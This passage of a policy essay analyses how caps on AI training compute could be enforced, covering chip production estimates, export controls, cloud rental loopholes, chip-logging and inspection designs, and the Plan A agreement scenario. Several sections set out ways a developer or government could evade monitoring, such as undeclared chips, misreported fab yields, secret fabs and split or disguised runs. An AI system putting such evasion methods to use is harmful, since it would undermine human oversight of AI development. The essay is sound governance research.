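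The EU's law has some effect on foreign competitors. Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act* explains that it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer that trained a model on Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia would have to comply if it sold the model in Paris, but not if it kept the model in China. New York's act defines a "person" as an individual or a non-governmental organisation, so it seems not to cover a government training its own model.

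### How many chips a threshold takes

Take a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, which is about what Huawei's Ascend 950 manages with 8-bit numbers. Suppose that a developer gets 30 per cent of that speed in practice. In 100 days the chip performs

10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

The table compares the number of chips needed for training runs of three sizes with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei could make 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026. The last column shows how long each run would take on the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia.

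| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Share of estimated 950DT output in 2026 | Time on DeepSeek's planned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | 1.2% | 2.4 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | 12% | 24 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 193,000 | 60% | 121 days |

In theory, home-made chips already seem sufficient for training runs above the European and American thresholds. A 10^25 run would take four of the 1,024-chip systems that Huawei showed in July 2026, and a 10^26 run would take 38.

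This estimate could be too optimistic for the developer. The 30 per cent is a guess, and nobody has published a figure for training across tens of thousands of 950s. Training with 16-bit numbers would roughly halve the speed, so the developer would need about twice as many chips. DeepSeek also wants its new data centre mainly for running finished models, so it might not be able to spare the whole cluster for four months.

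The production estimate may also be too high. It includes chips that depend on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, whose supply is doubtful. Without those chips, the estimate falls to 80,000. A 10^26 run would then need almost half of the year's 950DTs, and the largest run in the table would be possible only if the developer also used other chips, such as the 950PR, which has slower memory.

For a regulator looking for evaders, electricity use matters as much as the number of chips. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, the three runs need about 6, 58 and 290 megawatts. A developer could hide a 6-megawatt run in an industrial estate without much trouble. It could also use less power by training more slowly, since 1,000 chips drawing only 1.5 megawatts would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. Inspectors would therefore find it very hard to police a cap at the EU's level through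 power use, but with a cap fifty times higher they would have only a short list of sites to check.

### Governments with fabs and governments without

A government with chip factories on its territory has some advantages in enforcing its own limit. It can send inspectors to the factories, register each chip's secret key before the chip leaves, and order the maker to install a meter. It can also withhold chips from companies that refuse oversight, as Belfield suggests. A country that imports all its chips would need a foreign manufacturer's cooperation for most of this.

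China could probably enforce a limit on AI training if it wanted one. Huawei and SMIC are both under its jurisdiction, and in 2025 Beijing reportedly made state-funded data centres remove foreign chips.

Although home chip production helps a government that wants to limit training, it also helps a government refuse limits that others demand. While Chinese developers depended on imported chips, the United States could in principle have made accepting limits on training a condition of sale. Belfield's proposal relies on this kind of incentive, which weakens as Huawei's output grows.

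A government may also be reluctant to police a company that it finances. If officials have spent billions on a national chipmaker and want its biggest customer to catch up with OpenAI, inspectors in the fab won't achieve much. This is a problem in any country where the state treats an AI developer as a strategic asset.

The US government can give orders to the American companies that design most AI chips, but its inspectors would need Taiwan's permission to count chips at TSMC's fabs. The chips most likely to escape an American rule may be those that American companies such as Amazon or Microsoft design for their own data centres. The companies never sell these chips, so a rule that applies to sales could miss them, though a rule on data centres would cover them.

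A country without fabs, such as Malaysia, can monitor imports instead. The 39,000 chips for a 10^26 training run would fill about 4,800 eight-chip servers, and only a few companies import servers on that scale. The 3,900 chips for a 10^25 run would fill fewer than 500 servers, which an importer could more easily pass off as ordinary equipment.

Customs officers might struggle to recognise a relabelled chip, but the electricity company has to approve a new 58-megawatt connection whichever chips it will power. Malaysia may get help from Washington in tracing Nvidia chips, but it can't count on similar help with Huawei's.

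### The American warning about Ascend chips

The United States tried to extend its control to chips it neither makes nor sells when it issued a warning about Ascend chips in May 2025. The warning, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), applies to companies everywhere.

BIS thinks it highly probable that the makers of advanced Chinese chips used American technology, software or machinery, which would bring the chips under US export rules. It then presumes that somebody broke those rules in designing or producing them. General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in an item while knowing of such a violation. The wording, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), covers buying, financing, storing, using and servicing the item as well as selling it.

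The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but it covers any Chinese chip that meets the performance limits for control. The later 950 appears to qualify, with a total processing performance of about 8,000 against a limit of 4,800. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* notes that a company could in theory rebut the presumptions, although this would be difficult in practice.

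The guidance would support an American cap on training mainly by deterring evasion. If the Texas company used Ascends to break the cap, it would risk an export charge as well as the penalty for breaking it. It probably wouldn't have chosen Ascends anyway, since it can buy better chips at home and Huawei has few to spare. The guidance does much less to limit Chinese competition, because a company in Hangzhou that does all its business in China can largely ignore it.

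It could even make evasion harder to detect in other countries. A Malaysian data centre that reported 4,000 Ascend chips to its own government would create a record that BIS might use against it. Owners would have a reason to hide these chips from the register, even if its rules were the same for every manufacturer's chips. Malaysia could reduce the problem by promising to keep the register confidential, if owners believed the promise.

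According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, BIS also warned at about the same time that supplying chips to a cloud company may require a licence if the chips help to train models for customers headquartered in China. This rule depends on who is training the model, and it applies even when the chips never leave a data centre in a third country.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer who can't train at home may be able to rent chips abroad. Whether this violates a domestic limit depends on how the government wrote it. If an American limit covered only data centres in the United States, an American company could train in Abu Dhabi, while a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia would have to comply. If the limit covered only American developers, the American company would have to comply in Abu Dhabi, but the Chinese company in Virginia would not. To close both gaps, a government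 has to regulate the data centres on its territory and its own developers wherever they train.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how Chinese companies have rented American chips. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s through a Japanese provider. Such arrangements were legal at the time.

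INF Tech appears to have rented enough chips to train a new advanced model. A B200 has a peak speed of about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At 30 per cent of that speed, INF Tech's 2,300 would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, well above the EU threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 would perform 1.7 × 10^26. DeepSeek's larger V4 model also seems to have taken about as many Blackwells to train as INF Tech rented. Tan reports a contrary argument that the danger from individual renters may be small, because INF Tech had enough chips to adjust an advanced model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

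Tan identified two gaps in American law as of May 2026, which let Chinese companies rent American chips in third countries and inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed by then, would address both gaps by allowing BIS to treat remote use as an export.

The American rule of November 2026 made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in third countries. A data centre can rent them about 750 H100s before its suppliers need a licence. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, these chips would perform about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Three data centres just below the limit could together reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, and 26 could reach 10^26.

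Splitting a training run between sites slows it down, but Tan warns that renters can do this to hide the run's size, and that they can also rent through shell companies. He expected a rule covering only foreign data centres to encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States.

There is a case for letting Chinese developers rent American clusters. Tan points out that US intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. If a Chinese developer moves from a rented American cluster to Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, the United States can no longer monitor or stop the training run. Chinese companies seem to understand this, and Tan thinks this is probably why they prefer to rent in third countries.

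A ban on rentals could slow a competitor that has too few chips at home, but it may leave Washington knowing less about that competitor's activities. Chatham House argues that developers usually get round national rules by using gaps between jurisdictions, and it wants allied governments to check cloud customers together.

### Ball's case against controlling computation at home

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025), published in April, argues that control over computing power is a poor basis for domestic regulation. Ball accepts that chips are easier to regulate than software and thinks the export controls on China worked reasonably well. But those controls exist to deny computing power to an adversary, and he thinks it would be senseless for a country to deny it to its own economy.

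He also objects to chips that inspect the work they are doing. Such a chip could detect harmful uses of a model even if the developer had published it for anyone to download. But it would contain a government-ordered weakness that hackers might find. Ball mentions the American law that made telephone companies build in access for police wiretaps. Chinese hackers later appear to have exploited that access. People who wanted privacy might move to an underground market of ordinary computers and scattered hardware.

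Ball expects each new control to give other countries another reason to build their own chips. He thinks a rival supply will inevitably emerge, and that American controls will then stop working as a tool of foreign policy.

His objection to surveillance is strong, and it resembles the reason customers rejected the Clipper chip. It has less force against a rule that requires a company to report the total size of a training run, because nobody has to look at the computation itself. A government considering a cap does want to limit computing power at home, at least for the very largest runs, and calling that senseless assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

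The underground market so far looks too small to threaten a cap on very large runs. Ball cites INTELLECT-1, a 2024 project that trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using computers in several countries. By the formula above, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the EU threshold. Such projects may have grown since, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than a thousand times as much computation as INTELLECT-1.

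Ball's point about efficiency is harder to answer. He estimates that algorithms improve by roughly 400 per cent a year. Even if that means only a fourfold gain, a capability that takes 39,000 chips today would take about 9,600 next year and 2,400 the year after. A cap fixed in FLOP would then allow increasingly dangerous models each year, and a government that kept lowering the cap would have to monitor more sites, including smaller ones.

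Ball would regulate frontier AI companies, including their security and internal practices, instead of individual models. Companies could choose to accept oversight from government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Foreign chips would not weaken this approach, because it covers a company whatever chips it trains on. But it is voluntary, so it would do little to stop a developer who wants to evade a limit.

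### Whether one country should hold back alone

One argument against limiting training only in the United States is that American companies would stop at the cap while Chinese companies went past it, so the dangerous models would still be built and China would own them. This argument gets stronger as China makes more chips, because the United States then has less power to slow China by other means.

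The usual reply is that the United States has enough of a lead in computing power to slow down for a while. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Ball expects any given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a country with one twenty-fifth of the computing power could reach today's best capability in about 17 months. Counting only the fourfold yearly gain from better algorithms, it would take about 28 months.

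These are very rough figures for how long the United States could stop advancing before China caught up. They are based on the assumptions that American methods become known in China and that national chip output determines what a single developer can do. Rented and smuggled chips would shorten the time.

How much time a cap gains also depends on its level. DeepSeek's planned cluster could exceed 10^26 FLOP in less than a month, so American companies capped at that level might lose their lead almost at once. A 10^28 FLOP run would need 3.9 million chips like those in the example, running for 100 days. That is more than twice the number of Ascends that Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make in 2026. With a cap at that level, American companies would be much less likely to fall behind, but they could also do runs a hundred times larger than those California thinks need attention. The extra time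 helps only if somebody uses it, for instance to make the models safer.

Another reply is that some of the danger falls on the developer's own country. If an American company loses control of a model, or criminals steal it, Americans may be among the first victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American and a Chinese project each carry an independent 10 per cent risk of a disaster that would harm both countries. The chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. Stopping the American project would cut this to 10 per cent, so the United States would be safer unless the Chinese project's risk then rose above 19 per cent.

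This calculation leaves out what China might do with a lead. People who fear Chinese military superiority more than an accident will want the American project to continue, while those who think no one can yet control such models will see less value in building one first. Better estimates of chip output wouldn't settle this disagreement, but would help both sides judge how soon they have to face it.

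A government can also make its restraint conditional. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. It extended the pause several times, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, having given up only 18 months of tests. An American cap on AI training could similarly expire if a Chinese developer exceeded it.

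Tan describes how the United States could hold back restrictions on cloud computing and threaten to impose them if Chinese AI became more dangerous. He notes that it can use this threat only once, and that using it would invite retaliation, since China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets. The threat also weakens as Chinese companies get more chips of their own.

A conditional cap requires each country to notice when the other exceeds it. Seismometers could detect most nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run on Huawei Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia produces no such signal. If the developer did not disclose the run, the United States might find out only when the finished model appeared, unless the two governments had agreed on a way to check each other's chips.

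## International agreements that try to count every chip

If China and the United States both accepted the same cap on training, the company in Hangzhou would have to obey it. It could still train on Huawei chips, but Huawei would also be bound by the agreement. If Taiwan and the few other places with advanced fabs joined, no major supplier would remain unregulated. This is why an agreement between governments is the main remedy people propose for home-made chips.

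An agreement only helps if each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Several groups have described how inspectors might check this, but their designs and scenarios have not been tested.

### Checking what a chip has been doing

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model, sets out an early design that combines logs on the chips, records in the data centre and a register of who owns each chip.

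The firmware pauses the chip's work at random moments and copies the part of the AI model in the chip's memory. It then computes a short fingerprint of the copy and either stores it on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in a harmless model just before it.

The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and versions of the model saved along the way. When inspectors find a fingerprint on a chip, the owner has to produce the transcript of the run that led to it. Inspectors then repeat a few short stretches of the training on a neutral cluster to check whether they get the same result. The owner's data never leaves that cluster. A genuine transcript shows how much computation the run used, which inspectors can compare with the cap.

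Inspectors choose chips at random from the register, which tracks each chip from the fab to its current owner. They examine each chosen chip where it is kept or at a neutral site, checking its serial number, looking for tampering and reading its fingerprints. Shavit wants people to inspect the chips in person because most attacks on a chip's electronic security leave damage an inspector could see.

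The transcripts are the weakest technical part of the design. Researchers have found ways to fake the records in a similar earlier scheme, and Shavit leaves a reliable method to future work. There is also no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Until there is, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, so the guarantee would cover only the rest.

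### How many chips inspectors need to see

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip, only at enough to catch one from each large run. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T),

where

- p is the chance of detection that the inspectors want
- H is the size of run they are looking for, in FLOP
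- a is the number of FLOP a chip can perform in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the owner has
- f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days.

H ÷ aTC is the smallest share of the owner's chips that could do the run. The next bracket is the chance that a chip saved at least one fingerprint during the period. Their product is the chance that a randomly chosen chip reveals the run.

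An owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100s could complete a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP in a year by using about 4,030 of the chips, or 4 per cent, at full speed. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those used in the run will have saved one within a month. A chip picked at random from the full 100,000 then has a 3.8 per cent chance of exposing the run. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it over the year, inspectors need to check 59 chips, or about five a month. Shavit's table gives 60 for the year.

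Strictly, the formula applies to a run that reaches twice the limit, because a fingerprint saved before the run passes the limit doesn't prove that the run broke it. Inspectors can catch the run sooner by looking for smaller runs, but that takes more work. The number rises to 771 a year for a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the same owner, and to about 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

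Several owners might each contribute a few chips to a shared training run, especially if their government told them to. Inspectors would then have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit calculated that they could find a training run of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, with about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the stock, and Nvidia alone may make 5.9 million chips in 2026.

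### Chips missing from the register

Suppose the owner registers all 100,000 chips but does the run on 4,030 others that it never declared. Inspectors could examine every chip in the register and find nothing. The 90 per cent in the example therefore depends on a complete count of chips, which has to start in the factory.

Shavit suggests continuously filming the key machines in each fab, then securely transporting the wafers to the plants that cut and package them. If any wafers went missing, whoever held them last would be responsible. The packaging plants are less concentrated than the fabs, so inspectors would have more places to watch at that stage.

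The production figures given earlier show how accurate the count would have to be. At the yields assumed there, a wafer produces about 20 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, so the 39,000 chips needed for a 10^26 run in 100 days would take about 2,000 wafers. That is less than 0.3 per cent of what SMIC could process in 2026, if SemiAnalysis is right about its capacity.

A fab could hide chips without hiding any wafers, by reporting working dies as scrap. In the earlier example, SMIC put 120,000 wafers a year into the Ascend 950 and 35 per cent of the dies worked. If it told inspectors that 34 per cent worked, the difference would supply about 69,000 chips a year. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the fab test its dies and destroy the rejects, but chipmakers don't like to show their yields to foreigners.

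Memory would be easier to check. If those 39,000 chips were 950DTs, they would need about 195,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or 9 per cent of projected Chinese output for 2026. A gap that size is much harder to explain as an error. Huawei could avoid this check by making a chip that uses ordinary memory, though it would not perform as well.

A country could also build a fab without declaring it. Shavit expects other countries to notice a new fab by monitoring sales of lithography scanners. This works well for a country that has no scanners, but China already has several hundred. At roughly 100 exposures per wafer, one of the best could process 2,000 wafers in about a month. A secret fab would also need dozens of other kinds of machine, a supply of very pure chemicals, and engineers who can keep a secret, and its yields would probably be terrible. Diverting dies from a declared fab therefore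 looks like the easier way to cheat, but inspectors would still have to account for every scanner, including those that a Chinese company says it has scrapped.

Shavit concedes that many chips sold before the agreement lack the security features the design needs, and that governments may not be able to find them. Inspectors could be sure of detecting only training runs that need more computing power than these chips have combined.

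### What later designs ask of a country with fabs

A cap on training at least deals with large, fixed equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects much more political resistance to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Harack also argues that research on verification now could make later agreements cheaper and reduce the security concerns they raise.

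Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the cheater is a well-resourced government. They propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers can also increasingly split a training run between sites, so several centres with about 5,000 chips each might have to count as one. Inspectors could begin with simple methods, such as visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

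One of the more promising ideas is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data with each other at full speed but allow only a little data in and out of the group. That would be enough to send users their answers but too little for the constant exchange of updates that training needs. This requires physical access to the data centre, but nobody has to see the owner's code. Most of the other proposed mechanisms need years of research before anyone could use them.

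This approach requires any country with its own fabs to let foreigners monitor them or verify its declarations soon afterwards. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will for that. They point out that concentrating chips in a few countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments that have to agree. That number rises again with each new country that can make its own chips. They also note that an agreement might be unnecessary for a while if export controls and good security kept the United States far enough ahead, although that depends on how quickly China's own production grows.

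Some proposals combine six kinds of check, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. One uses security features in the chip, two use separate devices attached to it, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Suppose each check misses a violation half the time, independently of the others. All six would then miss it one time in 64. But a hidden chip may have no working security features and no inspector's device attached, which leaves only the three checks that rely on people. Those three would miss the violation one time in eight, and they might miss it more often in a country that punishes whistleblowers harshly.

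Belfield proposes building up domestic rules in stages, along with an international system in which an agency would certify each country's regulation of large training runs. Countries without a certificate couldn't import AI chips. This would put strong pressure on Malaysia, which has no other way to get advanced chips. China would lose its imports but still have its own factories, and if it stayed outside the system, it could sell Ascend chips to other uncertified countries. The proposal therefore works as intended only if every major chip exporter takes part.

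*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how owners use them. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) closer or makes the limits harder to verify. That ban would presumably cover a method for spreading a large training run over hundreds of small sites.

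The research ban is meant to stop better algorithms from undermining the cap, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect banned research. The draft avoids the problem of a rival supplier by assuming that China, the most likely one, helps run the system. The agreement would also require the United States to give up much of the benefit of its lead in computing power.

### Plan A and the missing 1.5 per cent

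*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is the most detailed scenario for such an agreement. It describes a "Plan A", presented as a recommendation, not a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but isn't listed as a co-author, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres where each side could audit the other. Both countries would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, though Alexander thinks it could be ready in one to two years.

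Past export controls suggest that controlling new chips would not be as easy as Alexander says. Alexander's reason is that the companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", but the Dutch government, for instance, took 20 months after its reported agreement with Washington on chipmaking tools to extend its controls to more of the advanced DUV scanners. The plan also assumes that Beijing would let American auditors into SMIC.

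To find existing chips, officials would look for data centres that use as much electricity as a city and trace the remaining chips through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of all existing chips. He then makes a very different claim, that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under audit.

The forecasters estimate, with 80 per cent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of it. Alexander's 1.5 per cent is just above the top of that range. If China owned a tenth of the world's computing power, 1.4 per cent of the world's total would be 14 per cent of China's, and the United States might be able to audit only the other 86 per cent.

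The range comes from a model that assumes the United States carries out the plan well, and current estimates are far less precise. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. If officials could miss no more than 1.5 per cent of that total, they could miss at most 30,000 H100-equivalents. The gap between the low and high estimates of smuggled chips is more than 40 times that number.

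Inspectors under an agreement would know more than outside analysts do today. But the owners of smuggled chips have had good reason to keep poor records, and a government that planned to cheat could quietly collect those chips before inspections began.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The table shows what several hidden stocks could do if each H100 performed 10^15 operations per second and a training run used 30 per cent of that speed.

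| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Time for a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent of China's implied stock at the end of 2025 | 30,000 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 129 days |
| Secret Chinese project in one version of the scenario | 500,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8 days |
| Forecasters' median estimate, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million | 3.9 × 10^27 | 2.6 days |
| 1.5 per cent of the world's stock in 2029 | 3 million | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 days |

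These times apply only if all the hidden chips work together. A government that scattered them to avoid detection would need longer. It would also have to hide their power use. Half a million H100s with cooling would draw about 750 megawatts, though newer chips should need less for the same work. The forecasters consider a secret Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam, where it could presumably draw power without using the public grid.

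Even so, the missing 1.5 per cent would easily defeat a worldwide cap of 10^26 FLOP, but Plan A doesn't depend on such a cap. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario are used for AI research, so a secret project with 500,000 would have about half a per cent as much computing power as that research. The forecasters give such a project around a 10 per cent chance of secretly building AI better than the top human experts before 2040. Alexander says the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. On these figures, the hidden chips limit how long the agreement can safely last, which is one reason the plan has an end date.

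### Objections to Plan A

Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the forecasters individually give their own plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that they see a 48 per cent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The objection seems right about the politics, although the scenario can still help people find technical problems.

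Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls the plan half a deal because it has no procedure for making decisions. Suppose an audit finds 2,000 chips missing from a Chinese data centre. The Chinese government says it is a clerical error, and the Americans suspect a secret project. The register can't show which is right, so somebody has to decide whether to search further, impose a penalty or end the agreement. A register of millions of chips would produce small discrepancies all the time.

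The secret project might also need less computing power than the forecasters expect. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers may well publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Others replied that the plan includes serious measures to slow such progress. But the plan also requires AI companies to publish much of their research so that outsiders can judge its safety, and people on a secret project can read those papers too.

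Tom Davidson, another critic, worries that computing power would build up under the plan, so that if the agreement collapsed, both countries could turn far more chips to an AI race than they had when the agreement began. The forecasters propose placing each side's newest computers where the other side could reach them, so that a government that broke the agreement would lose them. This assumes that each government would put its most valuable machines within the other's reach.

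Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that a register of every AI chip would not lead to the state surveillance of ordinary computers that some people fear. The plan mainly regulates specialised chips such as the H100, which he prices at $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. A cheat couldn't easily replace an H100 with hundreds of small chips either, because slow connections and limited memory would waste most of their computing power.

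Alexander's defence is convincing for present hardware, though better algorithms would weaken it. He accepts that no agreement of this kind can work once people can train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, has since changed his mind about what should come first. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If so, a unilateral limit would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than a simple comparison of chip output suggests. But the argument applies to ideas and methods, and Huawei would keep making chips in the meantime.

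### What carries over from nuclear inspections

Shavit cites the nuclear inspection system as a precedent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, much as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency has checked how countries use the equipment rather than banning it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while 33 have nuclear power.

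Nuclear inspectors also have to deal with small errors in large totals. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a 1 per cent measuring error could leave enough for ten bombs unaccounted for, so inspectors use cameras and seals as well as measurements. Chip inspectors who have to rely on a fab's reported yield would need similar extra checks.

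Undeclared sites caused the worst failure of the nuclear inspection system. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere, and inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then gave the agency more power to look beyond declared sites. Inspectors under an agreement on chips would need that power from the start.

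Other parts of the comparison with nuclear controls fail. A training run leaves no traces like the particles from enrichment that inspectors can pick up with a cotton swab. The number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes. If inspectors miss a run, the developer can copy the finished model any number of times, so finding the chips afterwards won't undo the damage.

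An agreement on AI chips would differ from the Non-Proliferation Treaty most in whom inspectors visit. The treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, but not in the five nuclear powers it recognises. A chip agreement would have to begin with the United States and China, the equivalent of those powers, because they have the most to hide. The treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles are a closer match, but their inspectors had a few hundred missiles and bombers to count on each side, rather than millions of chips. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

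### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed on little about AI so far. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, published by the US Sandia National Laboratories, suggests building on their November 2024 agreement about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. That agreement covered one use of AI, not how many chips either country owned.

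They went further when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement kept "AI". China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

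The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In a speech that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they were still setting up the incident channel.

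Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to set up a way to report incidents to each other, rather than comprehensive rules on AI. Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted earlier on DeepSeek, gave the example of an incident in which an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

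Neither government's announcement mentions a cap on training, a register of chips or visits to fabs. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips took effect just over a week after Bessent's speech.
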